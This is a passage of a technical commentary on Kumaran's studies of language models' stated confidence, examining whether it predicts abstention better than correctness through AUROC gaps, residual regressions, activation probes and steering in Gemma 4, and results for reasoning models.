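Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, stated confidence had an average gap of +0.16. The average gap for token probabilities was indistinguishable from zero across the 23 combinations that had them. The gap for stated confidence persisted when Kumaran removed the abstention prompt's warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The pattern is consistent, but the 46 combinations reuse the same models and many of the same questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

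Stated confidence can show a large gap without predicting abstention especially well. For GPT-4o, token probabilities predicted abstention better. The clearer difference is that stated confidence is worse at predicting correctness.

### An honest estimate can also produce a gap

A positive gap could appear even if stated confidence were a perfect estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model abstains exactly when its confidence is below 0.6. Confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1.

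Its AUROC for correctness must be lower, because some answers given with 90% confidence are wrong and some given with 20% confidence are right. Among right answers, the density of confidence *c* is 2*c*, and the share of wrong answers with confidence below *c* is 2*c* − *c*². The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is therefore:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ 2*c*(2*c* − *c*²) d*c* = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

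The gap is 0.17, almost the same as the average Kumaran found. In general, a graded signal predicts a threshold decision based on it better than it predicts an uncertain fact about the world. Token probabilities can show no gap simply because the model doesn't base its decision directly on them.

Kumaran recognises this problem and contrasts two explanations. Under the first, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains when that estimate is too low. Under the second, stated confidence also contains a component that affects whether the model abstains but is unrelated to correctness. Kumaran uses the term "commit-readiness" for what stated confidence expresses.

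### Removing what token probabilities explain

To decide between these explanations, Kumaran uses token probabilities as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. A linear regression predicts each stated rating from the answer's token probability, and the remainder is the stated rating minus the prediction. If the regression predicts 70% and the model states 85%, the remainder is +15 points.

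Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain helped predict whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of token probabilities that stated confidence explained, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

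Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be random noise and would predict neither outcome. This holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision to abstain. In Kumaran's version of the noisy-estimate explanation, however, the model abstains when its stated confidence, including the noise, falls below a threshold. The noise would then influence which answers the model withholds, so the remainder would predict abstention.

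For example, suppose the evidence gives the answers to two questions a 60% chance each of being correct. The model rates one at 75% because the topic is familiar and the other at 45% because it isn't, though familiarity is unrelated to correctness here. If the model withholds answers rated below 50%, the remainders of +15 and −15 points perfectly predict which answer it withholds but don't predict which is correct. Yet the model was estimating correctness in both cases, and it let familiarity bias its estimate each time it assessed an answer.

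The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a component unrelated to whether the answer is correct. It can't show whether that component is readiness to commit or a persistent error in the model's estimate of its own correctness. Kumaran partly accepts this limitation, noting that a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

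A better test would vary the consequences of a mistake in the prompt that asks for the rating. If the prompt says a wrong answer would have serious consequences, readiness to commit should fall, but an estimate of correctness shouldn't. Kumaran changed only the later prompt, after the model had given its ratings, so the change couldn't affect them. Removing the warning from that prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

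### Remainders below chance

In four of the eight combinations, the remainder's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so right answers tended to have lower remainders than wrong ones. The subtraction alone can cause such a reversal, though Kumaran takes it as evidence that the remainder contains no further information about correctness.

The ten phrases allow only ten ratings, so many answers get the same rating. Among those answers, the ones with higher token probabilities are more likely to be right, but they also have higher predicted ratings and therefore lower remainders. In an extreme case, Gemma 4 rated its answers to MMLU-Pro from 0 to 100, and 98.6% of the ratings were exactly 100. The remainder had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80, and reversing their ranking would give 0.20.

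The median of 0.49 may therefore be too low. A second analysis avoids this problem by using both kinds of confidence together to predict each outcome. Token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the stated ratings typically added about 2%. The more informative of the two rating formats alone accounted for 16% to 64% of the explained variation in abstention. So stated confidence still seems to add mostly information about the decision whether to abstain.

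### Probes and steering in Gemma 4

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations at the first token after its answer, where earlier work had found a stored confidence state in Gemma 3. One probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, although the model had not yet seen the prompt about abstaining. Another predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.64.

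Part of this difference is expected. The same network makes the later decision from the same question and answer, so its activations should contain much of what determines that decision, whereas the answer's correctness depends on facts the network may never have learned. The same difference would also appear if the model based its decisions on a poor estimate of correctness.

The timing of the signal is more informative. The decision probe's AUROC was only 0.68 at the end of the question, and Kumaran concludes that most of the decision signal emerges after the model has committed to an answer. But the model hasn't seen the options at that point either, so the signal might come from reading them. In their steering study, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3's activations just before it answered already helped predict abstention, even after controlling for both confidence measures.

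The steering experiment in Gemma 4 tests whether the part of the internal signal specific to stated confidence affects the decision to abstain. Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probabilities. The two were moderately similar (cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers), so Kumaran removed from each the part that pointed along the other. Kumaran then added the remaining stated-confidence direction at the last token of the abstention prompt on 200 new questions.

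Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it, but by a smaller amount, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the remaining token-probability direction also changed abstention, so both kinds of confidence seem able to influence whether the model answers. This is good evidence that stated confidence is connected to a signal the model can act on. That signal could be readiness to commit or an estimate of correctness that the model uses in its decisions, since either would produce the same effect.

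### Reasoning models

Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than correctness in reasoning models. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median AUROC gap of 0.16. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, for example, the AUROC was 0.96 for abstention and 0.77 for correctness.

The argument from remainders is much weaker for these models, because token probabilities are a poor measure of their evidence once the written reasoning has reached an answer. Kumaran usually measured the probabilities 95% of the way through the trace, but even there they were often close to 1.

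Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where both were available. For Qwen3-235B in thinking mode on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.54 for token probabilities. Subtracting the part of stated confidence that token probabilities explain therefore leaves much of its information about correctness in the remainder. Kumaran treats token probabilities in reasoning models as only a partial reference.

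Even in models without reasoning, token probabilities don't capture all the information a model might have about its accuracy. Miao and Ungar, for example, used probes to find an internal estimate of accuracy that models don't normally state. The evidence for readiness to commit is therefore strongest for short multiple-choice answers without reasoning, and it relies on token probabilities as a good but incomplete proxy for that information.

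### Evaluation or readiness to commit?

In their earlier work on where Gemma stores its confidence, Kumaran and colleagues described stated confidence as "a richer answer-quality evaluation". They drew on two accounts of confidence from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence is read from the same evidence that produced the choice. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards, which allows an error to be noticed after committing to an answer.

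The earlier experiments supported a second-order account by showing that token probabilities explain only a small part of stated confidence. They didn't test whether the rest helps the model notice its errors. Kumaran's later analysis tested this for short answers and found little sign that it helps. Calling stated confidence "richer" is therefore misleading if it suggests a better judgment of quality, though stated confidence does draw on more than token probabilities.

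The two descriptions are compatible if the model evaluates its answer using cues that don't reliably indicate correctness. Kumaran suggests looking for such cues, including how easily the model generated the answer. The overconfidence circuit that Zhao and colleagues found also fits this explanation, because it responds mainly to whether an answer is the model's own.

### What this means for source attribution

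An accurate explanation of why a model's answers vary may not explain the confidence it states. When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, an option's probability is also the share of repeated samples that would choose it, apart from the rescaling used for calibration. In Kumaran's tests without reasoning, this probability accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in the phrase ratings. Even a perfect decomposition of answer entropy would therefore probably leave most of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

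Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between *The Kentuckian* and *The Gangster* because "first movie" is ambiguous, and states 80% confidence in whichever title it gives. After a clarification, every sample names *The Kentuckian*, but the model still states 80%. A decomposition that attributed the original 1 bit of entropy to ambiguity would be correct, but if the model said it was "only 80% sure because the question is ambiguous," that explanation would be wrong, because resolving the ambiguity didn't change its stated confidence.

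The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a repair changes the stated confidence but leaves the samples as divided as before. Training a model to state confidence that matches the agreement among its samples raises cMFG and should make this mismatch less common.

A crossed-repair test could detect both problems if, after each repair, it recorded the spread of sampled answers, the stated confidence and the decision to answer or abstain. Neither abstention study did this. Every question in the first study had a correct answer among its options, and neither study varied ambiguity or missing evidence, or asked the models why they were unsure. The studies therefore provide evidence about what stated confidence predicts, but not about which sources of uncertainty change it.
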